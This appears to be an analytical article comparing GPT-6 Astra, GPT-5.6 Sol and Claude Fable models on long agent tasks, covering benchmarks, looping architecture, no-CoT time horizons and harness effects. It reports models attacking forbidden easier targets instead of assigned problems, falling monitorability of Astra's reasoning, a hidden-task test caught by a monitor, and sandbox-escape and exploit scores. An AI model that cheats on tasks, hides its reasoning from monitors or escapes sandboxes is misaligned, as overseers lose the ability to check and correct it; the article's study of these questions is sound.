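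Alignment training, meant to keep a model within what its user wants, could also raise scores. Under METR's usual scoring of cheating, an agent that stops cheating can get a longer time horizon without any new skill, provided it can do some of the tasks honestly. OpenAI tested whether models would cheat by planting forbidden but easier targets next to very hard security problems. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs, so better behaviour can't have added much to its score on tasks this hard.

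### Large gains on some tests and small ones on others

The table gives the scores that OpenAI published at release, with two generations of Anthropic's Claude Fable for comparison. OpenAI groups AutomationBench with tests of professional work, while FrontierCode and DeepSWE test software engineering. The Coding Agent Index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, is a combined score, not a percentage of tasks.

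| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4 | 64.6 | 21.4 | 52.6 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 17.4 | 31.4 |
| Database migration (OpenAI's own test) | 42.7 | 63.9 | 50.3 | 57.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | 47.5 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Coding Agent Index | 65.1 | 67.0 | 67.2 | not stated |
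| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 67.4 |

Astra scored more than 20 points higher than Sol on each of the first four tests but less than 2 points higher on the last two. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

Part of the unevenness probably comes from the tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, about the same as Astra, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A test on which two such different models tie has little room to show an improvement. Raschka adds that using a shared harness may understate Astra's performance in some of the independent comparisons.

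The large gains also call for some caution, because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort, so the table doesn't compare the models at equal cost. On FrontierCode, Astra received extra instructions similar to those it gets in Codex, such as to avoid unnecessary test files. In a test on recently discovered browser flaws, Sol scored only 5.5% because of a 300-turn limit. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits, and Astra scored 39.0%. Most of the gap between the two models is real, but a turn limit can make an agent that needs more turns look much weaker than it is.

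OpenAI doesn't break these scores down by how long each task takes a person, so we can't tell whether the gains come from the longest tasks. One test in the system card gives better evidence about long tasks. Models had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, and each bug had taken experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI calls a meaningful improvement over Sol.

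The security company Irregular also tested the models on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, compared with Sol's six. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Counting only the scenarios each model solved at least once, the averages work out to about 66% for Astra and 45% for Sol. Astra seems both more capable and more reliable than Sol, though ten scenarios are too few to separate the two improvements with much confidence.

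OpenAI also describes much longer runs. Security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no guidance beyond that goal. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but on a version that turned out to lack some of the standard protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate run, it broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These are impressive results on real software, and much stronger evidence than a claim that a model stayed busy for a day, but they are hard to compare with anything else. Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task), so 29 hours could contain more than 1,800 hours of agent work. OpenAI gives no result for Sol on the same targets and no estimate of how long a human team would need.

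Astra is also better than Sol at using a long history. On a test of retrieving one of eight similar items hidden in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. This should help an agent find an early test result or instruction. At the same time, OpenAI introduced a new way for Astra to keep notes in Codex, so any improvements customers notice may come partly from the harness.

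### The same pattern in Claude Fable

Anthropic hasn't disclosed the design of Fable 5.1, which limits what a comparison with Astra can show. But Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 in much the same areas as Astra improved on Sol. It gained 31 points on the science version of Terminal-Bench, 14 on AutomationBench and 11 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It lost about 2.5 points on FrontierCode and DeepSWE.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore produced similar patterns of gains within about a week of each other. If a loop was responsible for Astra's gains, Anthropic either adopted one too or reached nearly the same result some other way. A simpler explanation is that both companies trained on more work of the kind these tests contain, and that the other tests have less room for improvement. This is only an inference from seven rows of scores, all from OpenAI's table, but it means that treating Astra's uneven gains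 as a sign of a new architecture is risky.

Astra and Fable 5.1 have similar scores on some tests. Astra leads by only about 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 leads on the index of general ability, 65.7 to 61.2. Astra's lead is larger on AutomationBench (10 points) and the science tasks (12 points).

### Training recipe or loop

Raschka thinks that Astra's success is "likely primarily due to" better training recipes and data, and that The Information overestimates what looping contributed. Before the release, Raschka had first set out to "debunk" some of the excitement, arguing that looping just means using the same layers again. Studies that compare looped and ordinary models using the same amount of computation support this view. In SMELT, a carefully adjusted loop saved at most 18% of the training computation. It would be surprising if a saving of that size raised a score from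 18% to 41%.

Those studies used much smaller models and didn't test long tasks, so a loop could help Astra more than their results suggest. Raschka's view is an expert judgement about a closed model, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that would test it.

Some accounts give looping a larger role. Kahn cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the matched comparisons. Ouro roughly matched a model with three times as many parameters, but with four loops it needed more computation per token. Savings that large are plausible for parameters, or against a poorly chosen baseline, but not as a general estimate of how much computing power looping saves.

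Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), arguing that general progress can't explain all of the change in how Astra reasons, including its unexpectedly good results on mathematics without a chain of thought. Recurrent depth is one of several possible explanations. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, whom Mowshowitz quotes, instead attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and rules out architecture changes. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can see the design, but it also has an interest in the answer. The dispute is mostly about what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which may have little to do with whether it can finish a week of work.

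Astra's token use is a rough test of the looping view. In SRE-Bench, models work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The programs are private, so they are unlikely to be in the models' training data. With four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, and Astra wrote about a quarter as many tokens. Pachocki's statement implies that Astra is at most four times as deep as Sol. Even at that depth, Astra's total serial computation (tokens times depth) would be about the same as Sol's, so more serial computation can't explain this gain.

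A loop could still have used the same total better, because each step passes on more information than a written token does. But training can also shorten reasoning. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and sees this as the ordinary difference between a weaker and a stronger model.

If OpenAI had used loops instead of parameters, Astra should also be relatively good at reasoning and relatively poor at recalling facts. Its scores only partly fit this. It beats Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (97.6% to 87.8%) but loses on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects (57.2% to 65.0%). It is slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Heavy training on mathematics would produce similar results.

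### What a smaller sibling suggests about scale

OpenAI added a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September. According to the updated system card, it uses "the same types of data and training" as Astra. Yet on several hard agent tasks, it did not do much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the new data and training alone don't explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
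|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: turn a known flaw into a working attack | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench: break out of restricted software | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SEC-Bench Pro: find flaws in large programs | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |

GPT-6 Sol also did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at debugging OpenAI's research experiments. But on ExploitGym, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote a similar number of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was higher, though it wrote far more tokens to reach it.

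Astra evidently has something that GPT-6 Sol lacks. More parameters are an obvious candidate, since GPT-6 Sol is the cheaper model. Astra may also have more loops or have had much more of the same training, since "the same types" doesn't mean the same amount. The comparison counts against the idea that a better recipe would have produced Astra's results at any model size. It counts less against a broader version of Raschka's view, in which the recipe works best on a large model with a lot of computation.

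The reported training hardware, about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, is consistent with a large model but doesn't prove that Astra is one. The number of chips affects how fast OpenAI could train, but the total computation also depends on how long the chips ran and how much of that time they did useful work. OpenAI could have used that computation for more parameters, more text or more reinforcement learning. Outsiders would also need the same figures for GPT-5.6 Sol to show that Astra was a step up in scale from it.

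## GPT-6 Astra tested without a chain of thought

Agent benchmark scores reflect the combined effects of Astra's design, its training, its harness and how much it writes. Researchers can remove the effects of the last two by making the model answer immediately, without tools or written reasoning. Under these conditions Astra does far better than OpenAI's earlier models, which is the best public evidence that the computation it does before writing a token has changed. This is weaker evidence about long tasks, because agents can write out their reasoning as they work.

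### What an immediate answer measures

If a model's first token has to be the answer, its longest chain of computations is its serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a similar quantity, the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. A developer can work out this depth from the model's design, but outsiders can only test which questions the model answers without a chain of thought.

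The score still isn't a pure measure of depth, because a model can also answer immediately if it has memorised the answer, knows a shortcut or does much of the work in parallel. Memorisation was a serious problem in early tests. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that models often failed questions that combine two facts, even when they knew both, and that memorised answers explained much of their success.

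The test also depends on Astra following instructions, because OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns its reasoning off. Outside testers told the model to answer immediately and checked that OpenAI's interface showed zero reasoning tokens.

### *Think Fast* and the trend before Astra

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, applied METR's idea of a time horizon to answers given without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). A follow-up by the same authors, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested Astra on 37 of the paper's benchmarks. In 31 of these, the answer is a single token. The other six need longer output, which gives a model some room to reason in the answer itself. The questions cover mathematics, science, puzzles, programming and the detection of sabotage by other AI systems.

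Each question has an estimated human completion time. The analysis allows for errors in these estimates, corrects for lucky guesses, and weights all benchmarks equally. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

Before Astra, this horizon had doubled about once a year, according to Subramani, who later tested Astra on chains of facts. Greenblatt (2025) found in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that the horizon on mathematics doubled every nine months and was 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In that study, Opus 4.5 also estimated how long the problems would take humans. *Think Fast* predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

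### Estimates from 8 minutes to an hour

Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. These high scores make its horizon hard to calculate. The suite has few long questions, and Astra's success rate falls so slowly as questions take humans longer that the data hardly show where it would reach 50%.

The researchers therefore invented ten more benchmarks, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the 95% interval down to between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and they think the true figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The table shows how much the result for single-token answers depends on the invented data. The horizons are medians from repeated resampling of the questions.

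| Benchmarks included | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real ones only | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to beyond the suite's range |
| One invented, at 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three invented, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten invented, at 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

One reader objected that nothing in the real data suggests a score of zero on such long questions. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would surely fail longer ones of the same kind. That is reasonable for puzzles, but Astra does very well on some other kinds of question and might solve a fair share of two-hour ones. The upper limit of an hour therefore comes mostly from assuming a score of zero. The lower limit is firmer because it stays between about 6 and 13 minutes however many benchmarks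 the researchers add.

The 80% horizon hardly depends on the invented benchmarks either, at 43 seconds without them and 1.3 minutes with them. So although Astra can immediately answer some questions that would take a person hours, it isn't reliable even on questions that would take a person a couple of minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar estimate from competition mathematics. Astra's system card, published by OpenAI, lists the institute's figures as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase equals about three years of progress at one doubling a year. The institute had little time for testing and warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

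The competition mathematics problems in the *Think Fast* suite are a useful check, because Astra solved 77% of them and the fit needs no invented data. The fit gives a horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes. This roughly agrees with the result from the other set of mathematics problems, though Astra could have seen some of the problems in both sets before.

### Uneven gains

The scores on individual benchmarks are easier to interpret than the combined horizon. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. In the ARC-AGI tests listed in the table, the model has to find the rule behind a few coloured grids. KenKen is a number puzzle similar to sudoku.

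| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Two differences in method could have helped Astra slightly. It got a new prompt designed to prevent reasoning, and it answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 answered eight times with some randomness. Neither seems likely to produce a 54-point gain on ARC-AGI-2.

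*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that the gains are much larger on tasks that require serial reasoning. The chained lookup results fit this pattern, since Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten. Sudoku fits less well, because it also requires many dependent deductions, yet Astra gained only 6 points. Perhaps a sudoku needs far more steps than either model can take in one pass, so a moderate increase in depth would barely improve the score.

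### The effect of filler tokens

The researchers also put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, between the question and the answer. This raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12 points, to almost 90%. Using the numbers from 1 to 10 instead added only 2 points, and it lowered the score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

Counting helps because the model runs every filler token through all its layers, and the final position can use the results. This lets the model do more computation in parallel. But each layer can use only what earlier layers produced at other positions, so filler does not lengthen the longest chain of serial computations.

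This makes it harder to infer Astra's design from its no-CoT scores. If parallel work alone can add 12 points in mathematics, some of Astra's lead over earlier models could also come from doing more in parallel, for instance with wider layers. Earlier models can also use filler. In a later study, Greenblatt (2026) found that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

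### Chains of facts

Greenblatt's questions require the model to recall one fact to look up the next, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Each lookup is a hop. To make memorised answers and lucky guesses less likely, Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and used question types with many possible answers. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

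Subramani gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 24 new prompts, mostly of this kind, and collected 540 answers from each model. One of them asks for an element and starts from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Solving it takes six steps:

1. Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube.
3. The last national capital on the Danube, going downstream, is Belgrade.
4. Belgrade's airport bears the name of Nikola Tesla.
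5. "Tesla" has five letters.
6. The element with atomic number 5 is boron.

Subramani also asked shorter versions that start further along the chain.

| Starting point | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The end of the chain never changes, so if Astra had simply memorised a link between these questions and boron, an extra step at the beginning shouldn't have mattered much. The difference between the results for Ulm and the Danube is small enough to be chance, but the drop at six steps is large. Some of the remaining 20% may be lucky guesses, since most surnames have between four and ten letters.

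Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some facts are fairly rary, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, though both failed every attempt to decode a secret message. The sample is effectively smaller than 540 answers, because several prompts are variations on one chain, and asking a question 20 times measures a model's reliability on that question but not its performance on others.

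Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra fails some of them but solves mathematics problems that take people half an hour. The time a person needs for a task therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can do it without writing out its reasoning.

### Loops, size, training or memorised answers

Subramani at first suspected that Astra had been trained on the mathematics problems, but dropped the idea after the model did well on questions written for the test. Memorised answers may still inflate the 30.9-minute figure and some public benchmark scores, but they can't explain the results on the new chains, where Astra's lead over Sol was just as clear.

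Subramani suggests that looping could help a model chain facts by running it through the same layers again. Suppose the middle layers store which capitals lie on the Danube, but the model works out only in a later layer that the river is the Danube. Without looping, the model can't go back to the middle layers before it answers.

Greenblatt's results make it plausible that recall is the bottleneck. With tables of all the possible facts in its prompt, and the prompt repeated several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop ones. From memory, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which answered 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop ones correctly. A design that gives the model a second chance to recall a fact should therefore help where earlier models failed.

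But more layers would also give it a second chance. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written before the release, draws on the *Think Fast* experiments with open models, in which the no-CoT horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. By that rule, going from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 would take about 2.3 times the depth. Pachocki's statement about depth would allow that, because it puts Astra at up to four times Sol's depth. The rule is shaky, though, because the experiments had several confounders and, according to the post, loops will probably help less than new layers.

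The same rule also suggests that much of the growth in horizon came from something other than depth. At one doubling a year, the horizon grew about eightfold in the three years after GPT-4, and it grew almost ninefold again from Sol to Astra. Depth at most doubled over that whole period, which by the rule would increase the horizon only sixfold.

Better knowledge is one possible explanation. If a model has learned that Belgrade's airport is named after Nikola Tesla as well as it has learned the capital of France, it may need fewer layers to recall the fact, leaving more for the next step. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt chose better-known facts, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. A larger model, or one trained longer on relevant text, would learn more facts that well.

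Reinforcement learning may also matter. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning and was correlated with its ability to do without written reasoning. OpenAI said that architecture wasn't responsible for this control, but did not address no-CoT ability itself in that statement. Its researchers have instead credited greater intelligence. Subramani objects that this is hardly an explanation, because some specific mechanism must let the model do more steps before it writes.

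That complaint is fair, but a mechanism needn't be a new architecture. Training could teach the same layers to recall facts earlier or combine several steps into one. A loop probably contributed to Astra's results on chains of facts, and Raschka's description of looping as "just a tiny architectural tweak" seems less convincing here than for agent work. But results from small models give little evidence that the effect is large. Extra loops hardly raised Huginn's score on school mathematics when it couldn't write out its reasoning. If Astra has a loop, OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by running it with different loop counts and publishing the scores without a chain of thought.

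### Little effect once the model can write

An agent normally writes as it works, so a new ability to reason without writing may not help it finish many more tasks. Three of the *Think Fast* benchmarks also appear in OpenAI's release post, where the models could reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | Astra, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | Astra, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
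| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% | 94.6% | 96.0% |

Astra's very large lead on ARC-AGI-2 shrinks to 2.5 points when the models can write out a chain of thought. Sol could already solve most of these puzzles, but it needed a chain of thought to do so. The comparison is inexact because the older model isn't the same in both halves, and the sets of questions may differ a little.

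On coding benchmarks, Astra's lead over Sol was small on DeepSWE and FrontierCode but large on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If agents were limited by how well they reason without writing it down, a nearly ninefold increase in the no-CoT horizon should have produced large gains on all three, unless DeepSWE and FrontierCode have little room left for improvement. The gain on Terminal-Bench may still mean that unwritten reasoning helps with some agent work. Claude Fable 5.1 does almost as well as Astra on Terminal-Bench, so if its no-CoT horizon were measured and found to be low, that would show that a model can reach this level without Astra's ability. However, Subramani suspects that it may be hard to stop Claude models from reasoning at all.

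Unwritten reasoning probably improves speed and cost more than it improves the success rate. OpenAI says Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. In tests of how well monitors can follow its reasoning, Astra's chains of thought at medium effort were much shorter than Sol's. Over a long task, shorter reasoning leaves more room in the context window and may delay compaction. That could improve the success rate somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

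Hard problems still require a chain of thought. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on a software task, using problems for which Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions noticed every time. A working week is nearly 80 times as long as the 30.9 minutes that the UK AI Security Institute measured, so what the agent writes, the tools it uses and how well it recovers from mistakes must still account for most of the difference between giving a quick answer and completing a week-long task.

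## The same model with different software around it

The harness, the software around a model, partly determines what an agent can write down, keep and look up during a long task. It is a fourth possible cause of success, and its effects can look like those of any of the other three. If it lets the model search a set of files, the model seems to have stored more facts, as a larger one would. If it keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, the model can build on earlier computation, which can look like greater serial depth. If it runs tests and returns the failures, the model seems to have had better training in correcting mistakes. Researchers can isolate the harness's effect by running one model in several harnesses, since the model's parameters, layers and training then stay the same.

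### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own settings, which keep the model's private reasoning between actions and condense long histories.

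| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher score cost less to achieve ($18,817 against $26,098). At the same effort setting, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be noise, since ARC Prize doesn't average scores over several runs, or it may be that without private reasoning Astra writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

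OpenAI had explained in July why these settings matter, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

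Neither change gives the model any information about the games. ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats all developers alike and that a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. Both positions are reasonable, because the Standard harness tests how models perform under identical conditions, while the other tests how well a model works in the conditions its developer intended.

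The widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol mixes results from two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's launch coverage, gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. With OpenAI's settings, the scores are 99.9% and 38.3%, though Sol's is for the public games and Astra's is for a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Astra leads by about 55 points in one harness and 62 in the other, so the improvement is real, but the 7.8% score alone badly understates Sol's ability.

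Rankings of models from different developers are less reliable. Sol scored 38.3%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model, but Opus 5 didn't have the same help. NVIDIA later ran Opus 5 in its own agent system, AVO, which saves what the agent has learned and uses a supervisor to redirect it when it gets stuck. Opus 5 then completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA warns that the gap doesn't measure the effect of AVO, since the reasoning setting and other conditions also changed. Still, Opus 5 completed the same 183 levels in another harness, VISTA, so the 30.2% score clearly understates its ability at these games by a wide margin.

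A harness can also fit particular games too closely. Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's testing, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness built around specific public games. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, so this concern applies less to them.

ARC Prize promised to label its scores by harness, but the summary table in its *Results* gives one number per model. The table lists 30.2% for Opus 5 in July and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores may come from either harness, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the increase is due to the model.

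### What compaction loses

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary that has to leave things out, and the model must choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. OpenAI mentions that details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves can be lost. Losses also build up, because each new summary condenses the last one. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

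Codex also lets Astra keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next without repeated condensing. Astra can search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two related features of Codex's experimental mode. At each call, the harness reports how much room remains in the context, and the model has a tool for opening a new one.

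Searching old windows helps only if the agent realises that something is missing and can guess what to search for. It wouldn't have helped the shopping agent described earlier, which overlooked an instruction that was still in its context. OpenAI's launch post doesn't compare Astra's results with and without the notes, so outsiders can't tell how much the notes contribute.

### Recursive Language Models

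Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's prompt out of the model's context. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that reads parts of the prompt, sends pieces to fresh copies of the model or to a smaller model, and saves their answers in other variables. The main model sees only a short extract of what the code prints, so its context grows slowly.

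Suppose the text contains thousands of questions and the task is to count those about a place. A simple program can't classify the questions, and a model that reads them all at once is likely to miscount. In the recursive harness, the model can write a Python loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a copy of itself for labelling and then adds up the labels.

The table gives GPT-5's scores on four tests. CodeQA has questions about large programs, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers depend on several documents out of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model must label nearly every line of a text, and in OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of lines.

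| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive harness without copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive harness with one level of copies | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On the first two tests, an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive harness when it could read the text from a file. The gain seems to come from keeping the text outside the context, not from recursion. Recursion matters on OOLONG-Pairs, where the text is only 32,000 tokens long. That already fits in GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so a bigger window wouldn't have helped. The comparison is a little unfair to compaction, because the summaries came from the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which was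 used to save money.

These tests have long inputs, which isn't the same as requiring a long series of dependent actions. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the latter with an easier version of LongCoT, the benchmark of long connected problems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% in the recursive harness, and 65.6% in the harness with hints about how to divide them. In the harness without hints, its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Chess problems probably suit the harness because a program can do much of the work. So part of what looked like a limit on GPT-5.2's reasoning was a lack of tools.

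### Training a model for its harness

A harness helps only if the model can use it. Adding a second level of copies lowered Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48% to 26%. The reported cause was syntax errors in the model's code, which also affected the copies.

A follow-up paper, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), tested the harness and training separately. The researchers ran two Qwen models on eight sets of tasks with long texts, then used reinforcement learning to train the models inside the recursive harness on synthetic tasks. The table gives average scores.

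| Condition | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive harness, after reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The same harness lowered the older model's score by 7 points and raised the newer one's by almost 16. When the researchers trained the newer model on worked examples instead, it reached 58.5%. For that model, a little over half of the total gain came from the harness and the rest from training, but this split won't hold in general, since the harness made the older model worse. The gain from training may be larger than it would be on unfamiliar work, because the researchers designed the synthetic tasks to need the same strategies as the test tasks.

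Training in this harness can also carry over to longer inputs. In one case, the researchers trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and tested on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens. They attribute the carryover to the harness keeping each call to the model short and similar to those in training, so that a longer text mostly means more calls.

Their most direct test of a long task joined four problems in a chain, so that the agent had to solve each one to unlock the next. The model trained on worked examples solved 97.5% of these problems when it got them one at a time. At that rate, it would complete about 90% of the chains, but it completed only 55.2%. The model could already hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself. Advising it to do so lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%.

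Commercial developers also train models for their own harnesses. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations, and Cursor trained Composer 2 on the model's own summaries. A model's score in its developer's harness therefore reflects training for that harness.

### A million steps without an error

Harnesses can also make up for a model's mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate request that contained only the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new positions. The harness discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning.

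For each move, the harness collected answers until one of them led every other by *k* votes. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and, as the worst case, that all the wrong votes agree. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times that of the original. Every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, so the total chance of a wrong result is also ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the chance of a right one. Since one side must eventually win, the two chances add up to 1, which gives:

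chance that the winning answer is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The table shows how this compounds over a million moves when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The average number of votes per move is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), so raising the required lead from 3 to 4 improves reliability with only about a third more calls. GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one error in 1,000 when its replies were short, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only 3, and the run finished without a wrong move. They estimate that the more advanced reasoning models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

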